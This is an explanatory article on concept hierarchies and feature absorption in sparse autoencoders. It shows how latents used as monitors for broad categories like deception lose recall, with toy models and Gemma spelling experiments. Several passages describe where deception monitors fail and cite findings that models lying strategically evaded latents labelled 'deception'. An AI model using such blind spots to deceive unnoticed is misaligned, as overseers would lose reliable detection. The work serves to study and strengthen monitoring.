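# Concept hierarchies in sparse autoencoders, and why monitors for broad categories miss cases

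## What is a monitor for a broad category, and how can it miss cases?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its answer from them. Some of the information in those numbers never appears in the model's output. A monitor is a detector that reads the numbers and flags a chosen category, such as deception or a request for help with a crime. Interest in monitors comes mainly from AI safety. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) note in *Beyond Liars' Bench* that a detector restricted to a model's outputs can miss strategic deception, which is a reason to read the model's internal numbers.

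Many categories worth monitoring are broad. A monitor for deception, for example, should catch a model inventing a fact (fabrication), leaving out one that matters (omission) or overstating one (exaggeration). One way to build such a monitor is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the model's internal activations into units, many of which seem to stand for a readable concept. If one unit is labeled "deception", the monitor can track when that unit is active. This monitor can miss a large share of cases because of how the autoencoder divides them between units for broad concepts and units for narrow ones.

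### Activations, directions and dense probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a vector of numbers called an activation. This vector usually has thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely means anything on its own.

Researchers in this field generally assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, calls this the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in this way. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) defines "linear" to mean that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector. If one direction stands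 for "dog" and another for "France", the activation for a French poodle contains roughly the sum of the two, along with whatever else the model represents about the input. *Circuits Updates* also notes that some features may need more than one dimension, so a single direction per concept is a simplification.

There are more features than dimensions. Models seem to represent them all with directions that are almost at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. As a result, nobody can identify the features by reading the vector entry by entry.

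If the concept is known in advance, the simplest remedy is a dense probe: a classifier trained with labels directly on activations. Collect examples of deceptive and honest replies, record the activations, and fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid a) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b),$$

where $a$ is the activation and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe measures how far the activation points along $w$. Moustafa and colleagues train probes of this kind on the individual tokens of a reply, then average the activations over the whole reply at test time and count anything above 0.5 as deceptive.

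A dense probe needs a labelled dataset for every concept, and it can only find what somebody thought to label.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Its training consists of rebuilding activations from a few active units out of a very large set. It has two steps, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write as

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

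The first equation is the encoder, which turns the activation $a$ into a list $f$ with one number per unit. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero (some SAEs use a variant). The second equation is the decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{a}$ of the activation. The units are called latents. Some papers call them "neurons" or "features", but a latent is a product of the SAE's training and may not match a feature of the model.

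Each latent has two parts. Its row in the encoder matrix, together with its offset, determines when it fires. Its column in the decoder matrix is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires, and these columns together form the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts the two parts separately, so a latent's decoder column can represent a concept even if the latent fails to fire on some inputs where that concept is present.

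Rebuilding alone would not give readable units, because the SAE could use all its latents a little on every input. The training objective therefore includes a charge for activity:

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The sum is the L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. (In the version that Templeton and colleagues use, each $f_i$ is multiplied by the length of its decoder direction, so that the SAE cannot reduce the penalty by pairing small values of $f_i$ with long directions.) *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ReLU version alongside an alternative, the Top-K design. Top-K keeps the $k$ highest-scoring latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so a latent can be set to zero merely because others scored higher. Both designs produce a sparse code. The usual measure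 of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per input, and a lower L0 means a sparser code.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, but not all of it, so a monitor built on latents may miss part of what the model computed.

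Sparse autoencoders are attractive for monitoring because one training run yields millions of candidate detectors, including some that nobody would have thought to ask for. When the researchers asked the model to "forget" a word, it replied that it had, which is false because its architecture does not allow this. One of the latents active just before that reply was for internal conflicts and dilemmas. The researchers also built simple probes from the same few examples that had led them to particular latents, but could not interpret those probes from their highest-scoring texts. They add that this counts only against probes built from very few examples, not against probes in general.

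### How a latent gets the label "deception"

The latents in an SAE don't come with names, so people or another language model name each one by reading texts on which it fires and writing down what the texts have in common. For each latent they discuss, Templeton and colleagues print a few examples from the 20 texts on which it fires most strongly. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of SAE tests, automates the naming. A language model reads the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, plus others drawn in proportion to how strongly it fires, and writes a description. A second model is then given fourteen passages, ten of them random, and predicts from the description which ones activate the latent.

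This procedure says a good deal about precision and very little about recall. Write $C$ for the set of true cases of a category and $N$ for the set of inputs on which the latent fires. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap N|}{|N|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap N|}{|C|}.$$

Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags. Anthropic calls them specificity and sensitivity.

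In an invented example, 90 of 1,000 replies are deceptive: 30 fabrications, 30 omissions and 30 exaggerations. A latent fires on 28 fabrications, 2 exaggerations and 2 honest replies. Its precision is 30 out of 32, or 94 percent, and its recall is 30 out of 90, or 33 percent. Someone who reads the 20 replies on which it fires most strongly may well find that all of them are deceptive and label the latent "deception". They won't see the 60 deceptive replies it missed, because they are reading only replies on which it fired.

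Sampling texts more broadly gives only limited help. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bases each description on up to ten top examples and five more from each quarter of the range of activation strengths, then tests it on up to 50 active and 50 random inactive texts. Weakly active texts can't show where the latent fails to fire, and a random inactive text will hardly ever contain deception. The same paper adds a harder test, which uses inactive texts on which a latent with a similar decoder direction fires. This test is more likely to catch a description that is too broad, because its texts are closer to the concept.

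Some latents have labels that are broader than what activates them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that the public database Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate it, but code in one programming language, Dart, did. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cites a similar case from earlier work on explaining neurons. A neuron activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still received a high score.

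*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures how often a well-labelled latent fails to fire where it should. Tian, Tian and Hu gave a language model fifteen texts that activate a latent, had it write ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6 percent) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges compared a sample of the failed texts with the originals and rated 79 percent of them indistinguishable, against 83 percent for texts that had activated the latent, so the failures were mostly due to the latents rather than the new texts. The test is lenient for a monitor because the new texts imitate the old ones. A "deception" latent that fires only on fabrications would be tested on new fabrications rather than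 other kinds of deception, and could get a perfect score.

Recall also depends on the monitor's threshold, and a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. Researchers therefore often report AUROC as well, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with 0.5 being chance. In one test by Moustafa and colleagues, a dense probe caught 76 percent of the lies but had an AUROC of 0.31. Recall alone would not have shown that honest replies tended to score higher than lies.

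### Parents, children and the difference between splitting and absorption

Chanin and colleagues define a hierarchy between features as an implication. Feature $g$ is a child of feature $f$, and $f$ its parent, if

$$g \Rightarrow f,$$

that is, if $f$ is present every time $g$ is. Every fabrication is a deception, so "fabrication" is a child of "deception" as far as the meanings of the words go. Whether a model has features that obey the same implication is an empirical matter. The implication is also weaker than the everyday notion of one thing being a kind of another. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives evidence that one latent may fire only when another does although the two are unrelated in meaning.

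When an SAE has enough latents to represent a parent concept's children separately, two things can happen to the parent. One is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents divide the broad concept among them and each remains recognisable. For example, a small SAE might have one latent for dogs, while a larger SAE might have one for pet dogs and another for working dogs. Someone who wants to detect all dogs can read both. Templeton and colleagues saw a "San Francisco" latent in their smallest SAE become two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

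Suppose instead that the larger SAE still has a latent that looks like "dog", but it fires on spaniels, terriers and strays and not on poodles. A "poodle" latent fires on those, and its decoder direction includes the dog direction, so the reconstruction loses nothing. This is called absorption, and it arises because one active latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. Chanin and colleagues found both patterns in SAEs for a real model, Gemma 2 2B. The words that begin with L were split between two latents, one for the lower-case letter and one for the capital. In the absorption case, a latent for words that begin with S fired on most of them but not on "short", which had its own latent.

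Splitting is a milder problem for a monitor than absorption. Someone who sees a latent labelled "pet dogs" knows to look for other dogs in other latents. But a latent labelled "dog" can fail to fire on poodles, and nothing in the label or the concept of a dog would lead anyone to expect that.

### A monitor that reads one "deception" latent

A monitor for deception could read a single latent labelled "deception" and flag a reply whenever that latent rises above a threshold. It should catch fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, the three types of deception in DolusChat. This dataset by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave has roughly 65,000 examples, spread about evenly over the types. In each item, as *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes it, an assistant gets a role, a setting, some notes, one of them sensitive, and a question, followed by a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one item, the assistant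 oversees financial transactions at a health company, and its notes mention discrepancies in an internal audit. If asked about the accounts, such an assistant could fabricate a clean audit, leave out only the audit, or exaggerate the rigour of the company's controls.

The monitor's overall recall is an average over the types, weighted by how common each one is:

$$R = p_F R_F + p_O R_O + p_E R_E .$$

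In the invented example above, recall is 93 percent on fabrications, zero on omissions and 7 percent on exaggerations, which averages to 33 percent. If the test set had contained only fabrications, the measured recall would have been 93 percent.

Two different faults could produce this pattern. One is that the "deception" latent has gaps. In that case, the model represents deception with a common direction, which is also present in omissions, but on omissions a narrower latent fires and adds that direction to the SAE's reconstruction, while the "deception" latent does not fire. The activation still contains the information, and the fault lies in the SAE.

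Alternatively, the model may have no single internal representation of the category. People call both fabrications and omissions deception, but the model may handle them separately, with no direction common to both. A better SAE would not fix this, because there would be no broad feature for a latent to match. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses separate probes for sixteen types of deception, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) interprets that line of work as showing that types can be represented differently, though some overlap heavily. A latent may also respond to deception as a topic rather than to deception by the model. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies differs from telling them, and the texts they print for latents such as "treacherous turns" look like film dialogue and forum posts.

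When a latent fails to fire on a deceptive text, the cause could be a gap in the latent or the lack of a direction shared by the different types of deception. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla, 2025) reports that latents automatically labeled "deception" rarely fired while models lied strategically, and either fault would explain this. A dense probe trained only on fabrications can help distinguish between them. If it also catches the omissions that the latent missed, the two types share a direction and the latent has a gap. If it misses them, separate signatures become more likely, but the probe may have failed because it picked up quirks of its training texts that have nothing to do with deception. A probe trained on all three types at once could succeed even without a shared direction, because its single weight vector may add up three unrelated directions.

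## Why does training for sparsity stop a broad latent from firing?

If a "poodle" latent also writes the dog direction, the SAE doesn't need to fire a separate "dog" latent. The training objective determines both how much this saves and how much recall the broad latent loses.

### One merged latent costs less than two separate ones

Let $p$ be the direction of a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and $c$ the direction of a child, such as "short". Both directions have length 1, and they are at right angles. The child never occurs without the parent, so the only inputs that matter here are $p$ alone and $p + c$.

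Someone designing a monitor would want one latent that writes $p$ and another that writes $c$. On the input $p + c$ both fire with strength 1, which gives an L1 of 2 and an L0 of 2. Now let the child's latent write the merged direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, which also has length 1. Firing alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, it produces

$$\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}} = p + c .$$

The reconstruction is still perfect, but L1 is now about 1.41 and L0 is 1. Nothing changes on the input $p$, where the parent latent fires as before. Merging also keeps the dictionary at two latents.

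The total saving depends on how often the features occur. In Chanin and colleagues' main toy model, the parent occurs in 25 percent of inputs and the child in 5 percent, always with the parent.

| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents (L1 / L0) | Merged latent (L1 / L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ alone | 0.20 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| $p + c$ | 0.05 | 2 / 2 | 1.41 / 1 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.27 / 0.25 |

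The merged solution lowers the L1 penalty by about a tenth. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the merged solution has the lower total loss for any penalty weight $\lambda$ above zero. Chanin and colleagues used 0.00003.

### Recall falls with every absorbed child

The parent latent now fires on 0.20 of inputs, while the parent is present in 0.25 of them, so its recall is 80 percent. In general, if the parent occurs at rate $P$, and at rate $q$ together with at least one absorbed child, then

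$$R = 1 - \frac{q}{P} .$$

A second child that also occurs in 5 percent of inputs, and never together with the first, lowers recall to 60 percent. A third such child lowers it to 40 percent and a fourth to 20. If the children overlap at random instead, recall falls more slowly, to 64 percent after two children and 51 percent after three. But overlap also complicates merging, because two merged latents firing together would add the parent direction twice.

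Precision stays at 100 percent throughout, because every input on which the parent latent fires does contain the parent.

Suppose fabrications, omissions and exaggerations are equally common and make up all of deception. Absorbing one type reduces the recall of a "deception" latent to 67 percent, absorbing two reduces it to 33 percent, and absorbing all three stops it from ever firing. The last case is probably the least dangerous, because nobody would label a latent that never fires "deception" and rely on it.

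The formula also implies that the most common children are the most at risk. Absorbing a child that occurs at rate $q$ reduces the L1 penalty by about $0.59\,q$. It also lowers the monitor's recall by $q/P$, so absorbing common children reduces recall the most.

### The toy experiment

Chanin and colleagues tested this in a very simple setting. They represented four features as random directions in a 50-dimensional space, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, so there was no superposition. Each input was the sum of the features present, always at strength 1. Feature 0 was present in 25 percent of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 were each present in 5 percent. They trained an SAE with four latents, one for each feature, on 100 million of these inputs.

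When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. Each latent fired on one feature and wrote that feature's direction. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, still in 5 percent of inputs overall, and changed nothing else. The SAE still recovered features 2 and 3 perfectly, but the latent for feature 0 now fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the latent for feature 1 wrote the sum of the directions of features 0 and 1.

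This is good evidence that the hierarchy causes the broad latent to miss cases, because it was the only difference between the two runs. The SAE had enough latents, and the features did not interfere with one another.

Training for sparsity changes the parent latent's encoder but leaves its decoder direction exactly $p$. For example, an encoder that reads $p - c$ gives 1 on the input $p$ and 0 on $p + c$. The child latent's encoder still picks out $c$ alone, but its decoder now writes both $p$ and $c$. A researcher who checks the parent latent by comparing its decoder direction with the true direction of the concept would therefore find a perfect match, even though the latent misses one case in five.

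*Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, reports what happens without this asymmetry. In a tied SAE, each latent must read and write the same direction, so no latent can read $p - c$ while writing $p$. Tied SAEs recovered parent and child cleanly in the four-feature setting and still did so with more latents than features, but they failed with fewer. With 20 features and only five latents, two child latents each took on part of a parent that had no latent of its own, a problem close to feature hedging. Tied SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B also showed signs of mixed latents, so tying the weights does not fully solve the problem.

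### The proof, and what it leaves open

The appendix to *A is for Absorption* adds a short proof. It describes a whole range of solutions with a number $\delta$, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

- the parent latent reads $p - \delta c$ and writes $p$
- the child latent reads $c$ and writes $c + \delta p$

On the input $p + c$, the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child latent at 1, and the reconstruction is

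$$(1 - \delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

whatever the value of $\delta$. Write $p_{11}$ for the probability that parent and child occur together and $p_{10}$ for the probability that the parent occurs alone. The expected L1 is then

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10},$$

and it falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. With the toy model's rates it goes from 0.30 to 0.25.

That is lower than the 0.27 in the table because the child latent's decoder direction grows to length $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty in the proof ignores length. With the length-weighted penalty that Templeton and colleagues use, the penalty on $p + c$ is $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$. This decreases throughout, from 2 to 1.41, as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so the conclusion still holds.

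The proof shows that the loss decreases continuously along a path from the clean solution to the absorbed one, so gradient descent along this path would move toward absorption in small steps. By contrast, an L0 penalty stays at 2 for any $\delta$ below 1, because both latents still fire, and drops to 1 only when absorption is complete.

However, this result covers only one family of solutions, for features that are at right angles to each other and always occur at the same strength. Chanin and colleagues state that the conclusion depends on the SAE learning weights of this form.

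### When strengths vary, the parent latent fades

In a real model, features vary in strength. Chanin and colleagues imitated this by varying the parent's strength while keeping the child's at 1. Absorption still appeared, but the parent latent no longer always stopped firing when the child was present. With both features present, the parent latent fired at 0.22 when the parent's strength was 1, at 0.12 when it was 0.90, and not at all when it was 0.75.

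These readings fit an account in which the merged latent writes the two directions in a fixed proportion. Here it supplied about 0.78 of the parent direction, and the parent latent supplied the remaining 0.22. This is soft absorption (the paper's term is "partial absorption"). A monitor that flags any firing of the parent latent would still catch this case, but one with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it.

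Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. In another run, the child occurred without the parent 5 percent of the time. The parent latent fired at 0.67 when the child was present and at 1.00 when it was absent. Real concepts have exceptions, and this run suggests that a few exceptions weaken absorption but don't eliminate it.

Absorption can also occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs. The model had 12 features, with the parent present in 40 percent of inputs and the child in 60 percent of those. The same absorption appeared, because merging two directions into one latent leaves room for another feature within the fixed total, which improves the reconstruction. If the parent latent did not fire whenever this child was present, its recall would be 40 percent.

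### Why wider and sparser dictionaries should absorb more

A child can absorb its parent only if it has a latent of its own. A small dictionary may have no latent for "short", so the "starts with S" latent has to fire on that word. As the dictionary grows, more children get their own latents, and each can lower the parent's recall. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, who proposed a type of SAE meant to prevent this, describe a trade-off in choosing the dictionary's size, since a larger dictionary captures more concepts but leaves the high-level ones missing or distorted.

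This is awkward for anyone building a monitor, because the usual reason for training a larger SAE is to find more specific concepts.

Spare latents can stop other latents from firing even when the features have no hierarchy. *Broken Latents* describes an SAE with eight latents trained on four independent features, each present in 20 percent of inputs. A perfect SAE would have used four latents and left the rest dead. Instead, one spare latent represented features 0 and 1 together, and it fired in place of their separate latents when both were present. If that happened every time, the separate latents would each miss a fifth of their cases. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a "red triangle" latent that replaces "red" and "triangle", with the same reconstruction and a lower L0. SAEs for large language models probably don't have more latents than the model has features, so this second effect may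 matter less in practice than the first.

The case for sparsity needs a little more care. In the simplest toy model the strength of the penalty is irrelevant, because absorption costs nothing in reconstruction. It begins to matter once strengths vary, since the parent latent then has a correction to make, and the penalty applies to that correction too. Suppose the dictionary contains $p$ and the merged direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, and the parent occurs at strength $m$ alongside a child at strength 1. Minimising the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the L1 gives a parent latent that fires at

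$$\max\!\left(0,\; m - 1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\lambda\right) \approx \max(0,\; m - 1 - 0.29\,\lambda).$$

With almost no sparsity penalty, the broad latent fires whenever the parent is stronger than the child. A higher penalty raises that threshold, so the latent fires on fewer inputs. Consistent with this, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs trained on real language models.

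### Does training actually end up there?

Training does not necessarily find a solution just because it has a lower loss. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect absorption that does not depend on the sparsity penalty. They study the reconstruction error alone and look for partial minima, which are settings where changing only the encoder, or only the decoder, does not reduce the error. Training can get stuck at such a point even if a better solution exists.

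One of their examples is a "dog" latent that covers four breeds. They prove that if an encoder can produce this firing pattern, then for at least one breed, an encoder can also produce the pattern in which that breed has its own latent and "dog" covers the other three. They connect patterns of this kind with partial minima, which would help explain why careful training does not get rid of absorption. But the theorem covers which latents fire, not which directions they write, so it doesn't show that the new latent carries the "dog" direction. It also doesn't establish how often training stops at a partial minimum.

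The most direct test so far went against the prediction. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran an experiment that Lionel Levine had specified in a research agenda. The agenda includes a proof that the best possible dictionary for two nested features has one direction for the parent and one for parent and child combined, which is the merged solution derived above. Plascencia trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on 256 features packed into 64 dimensions, and varied how many formed parent and child pairs.

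None of the 200 SAEs contained a merged latent, even when every feature belonged to a pair, and none recovered the full set of features. The same was true of a further 3,300 SAEs trained with the more usual method of small random batches. Training instead produced a "diffuse" solution, in which the reconstruction was almost perfect, but most latents did not align with any feature and the codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones.

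The sparsity argument therefore shows what the objective rewards, which isn't always what training produces. It is less clear how far the result applies to the SAEs people use. Between 23 and 48 percent of Plascencia's latents were active on a typical input, compared with less than 0.03 percent in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs described earlier. The SAE's design probably matters too. On a synthetic benchmark with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, Tang and colleagues found that a ReLU SAE recovered none of the features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), while a Top-K SAE recovered about 85 percent. Absorption can only happen when latents roughly match features. When they don't, a monitor has a more basic problem, and Plascencia points out that reconstruction error can be low even then.

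### A second meaning of "absorption"

Some researchers use the same word for nearly the opposite event, in which several children collapse into one shared parent direction, so that "apple", "banana" and "pear" all become "fruit". *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines when this happens.

In their model each child has the direction $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$. Here $v$ is the parent direction, $r_i$ is what sets child $i$ apart, and $\alpha$ is the size of that difference. The directions $v$ and $r_i$ have length 1 and are all at right angles. When $k$ children are present at once, the activation is

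$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_i r_i ,$$

where the sum runs over the children present. The penalty is $\lambda$ for each active latent, so it applies to L0 and not to L1. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to code this activation:

- With one latent per child there is no error, and the total cost is $\lambda k$.
- With a single parent latent firing at strength $k$, everything that sets the children apart is missing. The error is $\alpha^2 k$ and the total cost is $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$.

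The parent latent is the cheaper choice when

$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and three children present at once, the threshold penalty is $0.25 \times 3/2 = 0.375$. At a penalty of 0.5, the loss is 1.25 with the parent latent and 1.50 with the three child latents, so training favors the parent. At a penalty of 0.3, the losses are 1.05 and 0.90, so training favors the separate children. If only one child is present, there is no threshold, because the loss is $\lambda$ with the child latent and $\alpha^2 + \lambda$ with the parent latent, so the child latent has the lower loss at any penalty. A reply that contains a fabrication and no other kind of deception would be an example.

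Every child latent in this model writes the parent direction, since $u_i$ contains $v$. Below the threshold, the dictionary has these child latents but no parent latent. Chanin and colleagues would regard this as an extreme case of absorption, while Zhang and colleagues count it as no absorption. Above the threshold, the parent latent fires on every case and the differences between the children disappear, so a monitor for the broad category would work well but one for a narrow category would be useless.

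The two accounts are consistent, even though they seem to give opposite advice about the penalty. Merging a parent into a child's latent loses no information, so any penalty above zero favours it, whereas collapsing several children into their parent loses information, so only a large enough penalty favours it. A code with one latent for the parent and one for what sets each child apart would suit both kinds of monitor, but its loss is $\lambda(k + 1)$. That is always $\lambda$ more than the loss with the child latents alone, so this code never has the lowest loss when the penalty is positive.

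In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues separate three notions of absorption and say that the threshold predicts only whether the dictionary contains a parent direction, not whether a latent fails to fire on some of its cases. They attribute these failures to the dynamics of L1 training. That explanation looks too narrow, because Chanin and colleagues also produced them in a BatchTopK SAE with no L1 penalty.

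Their synthetic tests support the formula. Over 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha$, the predicted switch to the parent latent was never more than about 5 percent off. This check mainly confirms the algebra, because it is a calculation on the same two codes from which the formula comes. Trained Top-K SAEs are a better test, and in 12 of 16 settings they switched within one step of the predicted number of active latents. The four misses were all in the largest families, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the differences between children.

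The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is weaker. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test using 50 families of nouns from the lexical database WordNet. For each family, they estimated the threshold and measured how often its members shared the same strongest latent. They predicted that members would share a latent less often in families with higher thresholds. The test required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but they found +0.41. They attribute the wrong sign largely to family size, which affects both quantities, and report the test as a failure.

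They then used the same families to develop another measure, which is how much more closely the SAE's decoder directions match the parent direction than the child directions. With family size held constant, its correlation with the estimated threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They kept the procedure unchanged, repeated it on new families, and got correlations of −0.61 and −0.91. Groups with randomly swapped members did not show this pattern, so it seems to depend on real families. However, once family size is constant, the estimated threshold varies only with how much the members of a family differ from one another, and on almost any theory a family with very different members would show a weaker common direction.

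None of this tests whether a parent latent in Pythia fails to fire on some of its children, or whether its children collapse once a penalty crosses the threshold (the SAEs were Top-K, which have no such penalty). Zhang and colleagues also added the parent direction to the model's activations at layer 6, which made words for the parent category more likely. Adding a child direction had the same median effect, so the experiment links the effect to the family as a whole, not to a separate parent direction.

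## How common is absorption in real language models?

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. It is harder to say how many cases a particular latent misses because of absorption, since the number depends on the SAE's width and sparsity and on what counts as absorption. Almost all of the measurements also come from a single spelling task.

### A category with known members

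Showing that a latent misses cases requires a list of the cases it should catch. The toy model came with one. For a real model, Chanin and colleagues chose a category that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. "Short" always starts with S, so the child ("short") always implies the parent ("starts with S"), and the model's vocabulary supplies the examples.

Their main model was Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each prompt gives a few worked examples ("tartan has the first letter: T") and ends with a new word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model has to give. Gemma does this well for both short and long tokens, so it must represent the first letter somewhere. The researchers recorded the activation at the word itself and trained a dense probe for each letter on 80 percent of the words, keeping the rest for testing. They then ran the same activations through SAEs with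 about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind.

For each letter, the researchers took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction. Usually one latent stood out, or at most a couple. No SAE matched the dense probes on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and low precision and high recall at high L0. Average F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter (rare ones such as Z did best at the lowest L0), so no single SAE would give the best monitor for every letter.

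Low recall alone doesn't establish absorption, because the latent might have too high a threshold, or several latents might each detect the letter in different words. To distinguish these cases, the researchers had to check which latents fire on a missed word and whether the model uses them.

### The word "short"

The first example is an SAE at layer 3, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the dense probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, and also fires on variants such as "SHORT".

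The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does. A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its strength times its alignment, so in units of latent 6510's usual strength the two contributions are roughly

$$5 \times 0.12 = 0.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 \times 0.6 = 0.6 .$$

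Latent 1085 therefore supplies about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 would have done.

The next step was to test whether the model relies on this contribution. An ablation sets one latent to zero and records how the model's output changes. Chanin and colleagues measured the output with

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25} \sum_{l \neq y} g[l],$$

where $g[y]$ is the model's raw score for the correct letter and the sum runs over the 25 wrong ones. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that only the missing latent could change the result. Ablating latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect of even 0.5.

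This doesn't show which part of latent 1085's direction matters, since most of it presumably represents the word "short" itself. When the researchers removed the component along the probe direction and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. The cosine between the two directions is 0.12, so that component makes up only about 1.4 percent of the latent direction's squared length, yet it accounted for nearly the whole effect on spelling.

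This is strong evidence, though for one word in one SAE. Another of their experiments may show the same thing on a larger scale. They tried to make the model name a wrong letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. This often worked in the best SAEs, but it changed the model's answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off latent 6510 can't affect a word on which it was never active, but they did not test that explanation.

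### From one word to a rate

To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. For each letter, the procedure is as follows:

1. Find the main latents. A k-sparse probe is a classifier that reads only $k$ latents. Starting from one latent, raise $k$ by one at a time, and add the new latent to the main ones if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary feature splitting, such as separate latents for "L" and "l", from counting as absorption.
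2. Collect the words on which all the main latents are silent but the dense probe is right. If there are more than 200, draw 200 at random.
3. Estimate the ablation effect of every latent on each of these words. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

The rate is then

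$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words that the dense probe correctly assigns to the letter}} .$$

The denominator of the absorption rate includes all the words that the probe gets right, even those the main latents detect. Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words that start with S, the main latents fire on 800 of them, and 50 of the other 200 pass the ablation test. The absorption rate is then 5 percent, although the main latents miss 20 percent of the words. The other 150 misses may have other causes, or they may be a kind of absorption that the test excludes.

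Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting the data. They report that a range of values would work about as well: 0.01 to 0.05 for the gain in F1, 0 to 0.05 for the similarity, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in ablation effect. Most absorbing latents had similarities of 0.05 to 0.15, well above the minimum.

In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate rose with width and sparsity but showed no obvious pattern across layers. It also varied widely from letter to letter, so an SAE's average rate would be a poor guide to the rate for any one latent. Anyone who wants to use a latent as a monitor has to measure its rate separately.

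Gemma Scope's SAEs all use JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU, so the researchers also trained their own SAEs with other designs. They used the standard L1 penalty on the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and a Top-K design on Llama. Absorption appeared in all three sets. They trained only a few SAEs because training takes a lot of compute. These are enough to show that absorption isn't specific to Gemma or to one type of SAE, but too few to rank the designs.

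The researchers give two reasons why the rate is probably too low. It excludes any word on which a main latent still fires, however weakly, so it leaves out soft absorption. It also requires a single dominant latent, so it leaves out words on which two latents share the absorbed direction.

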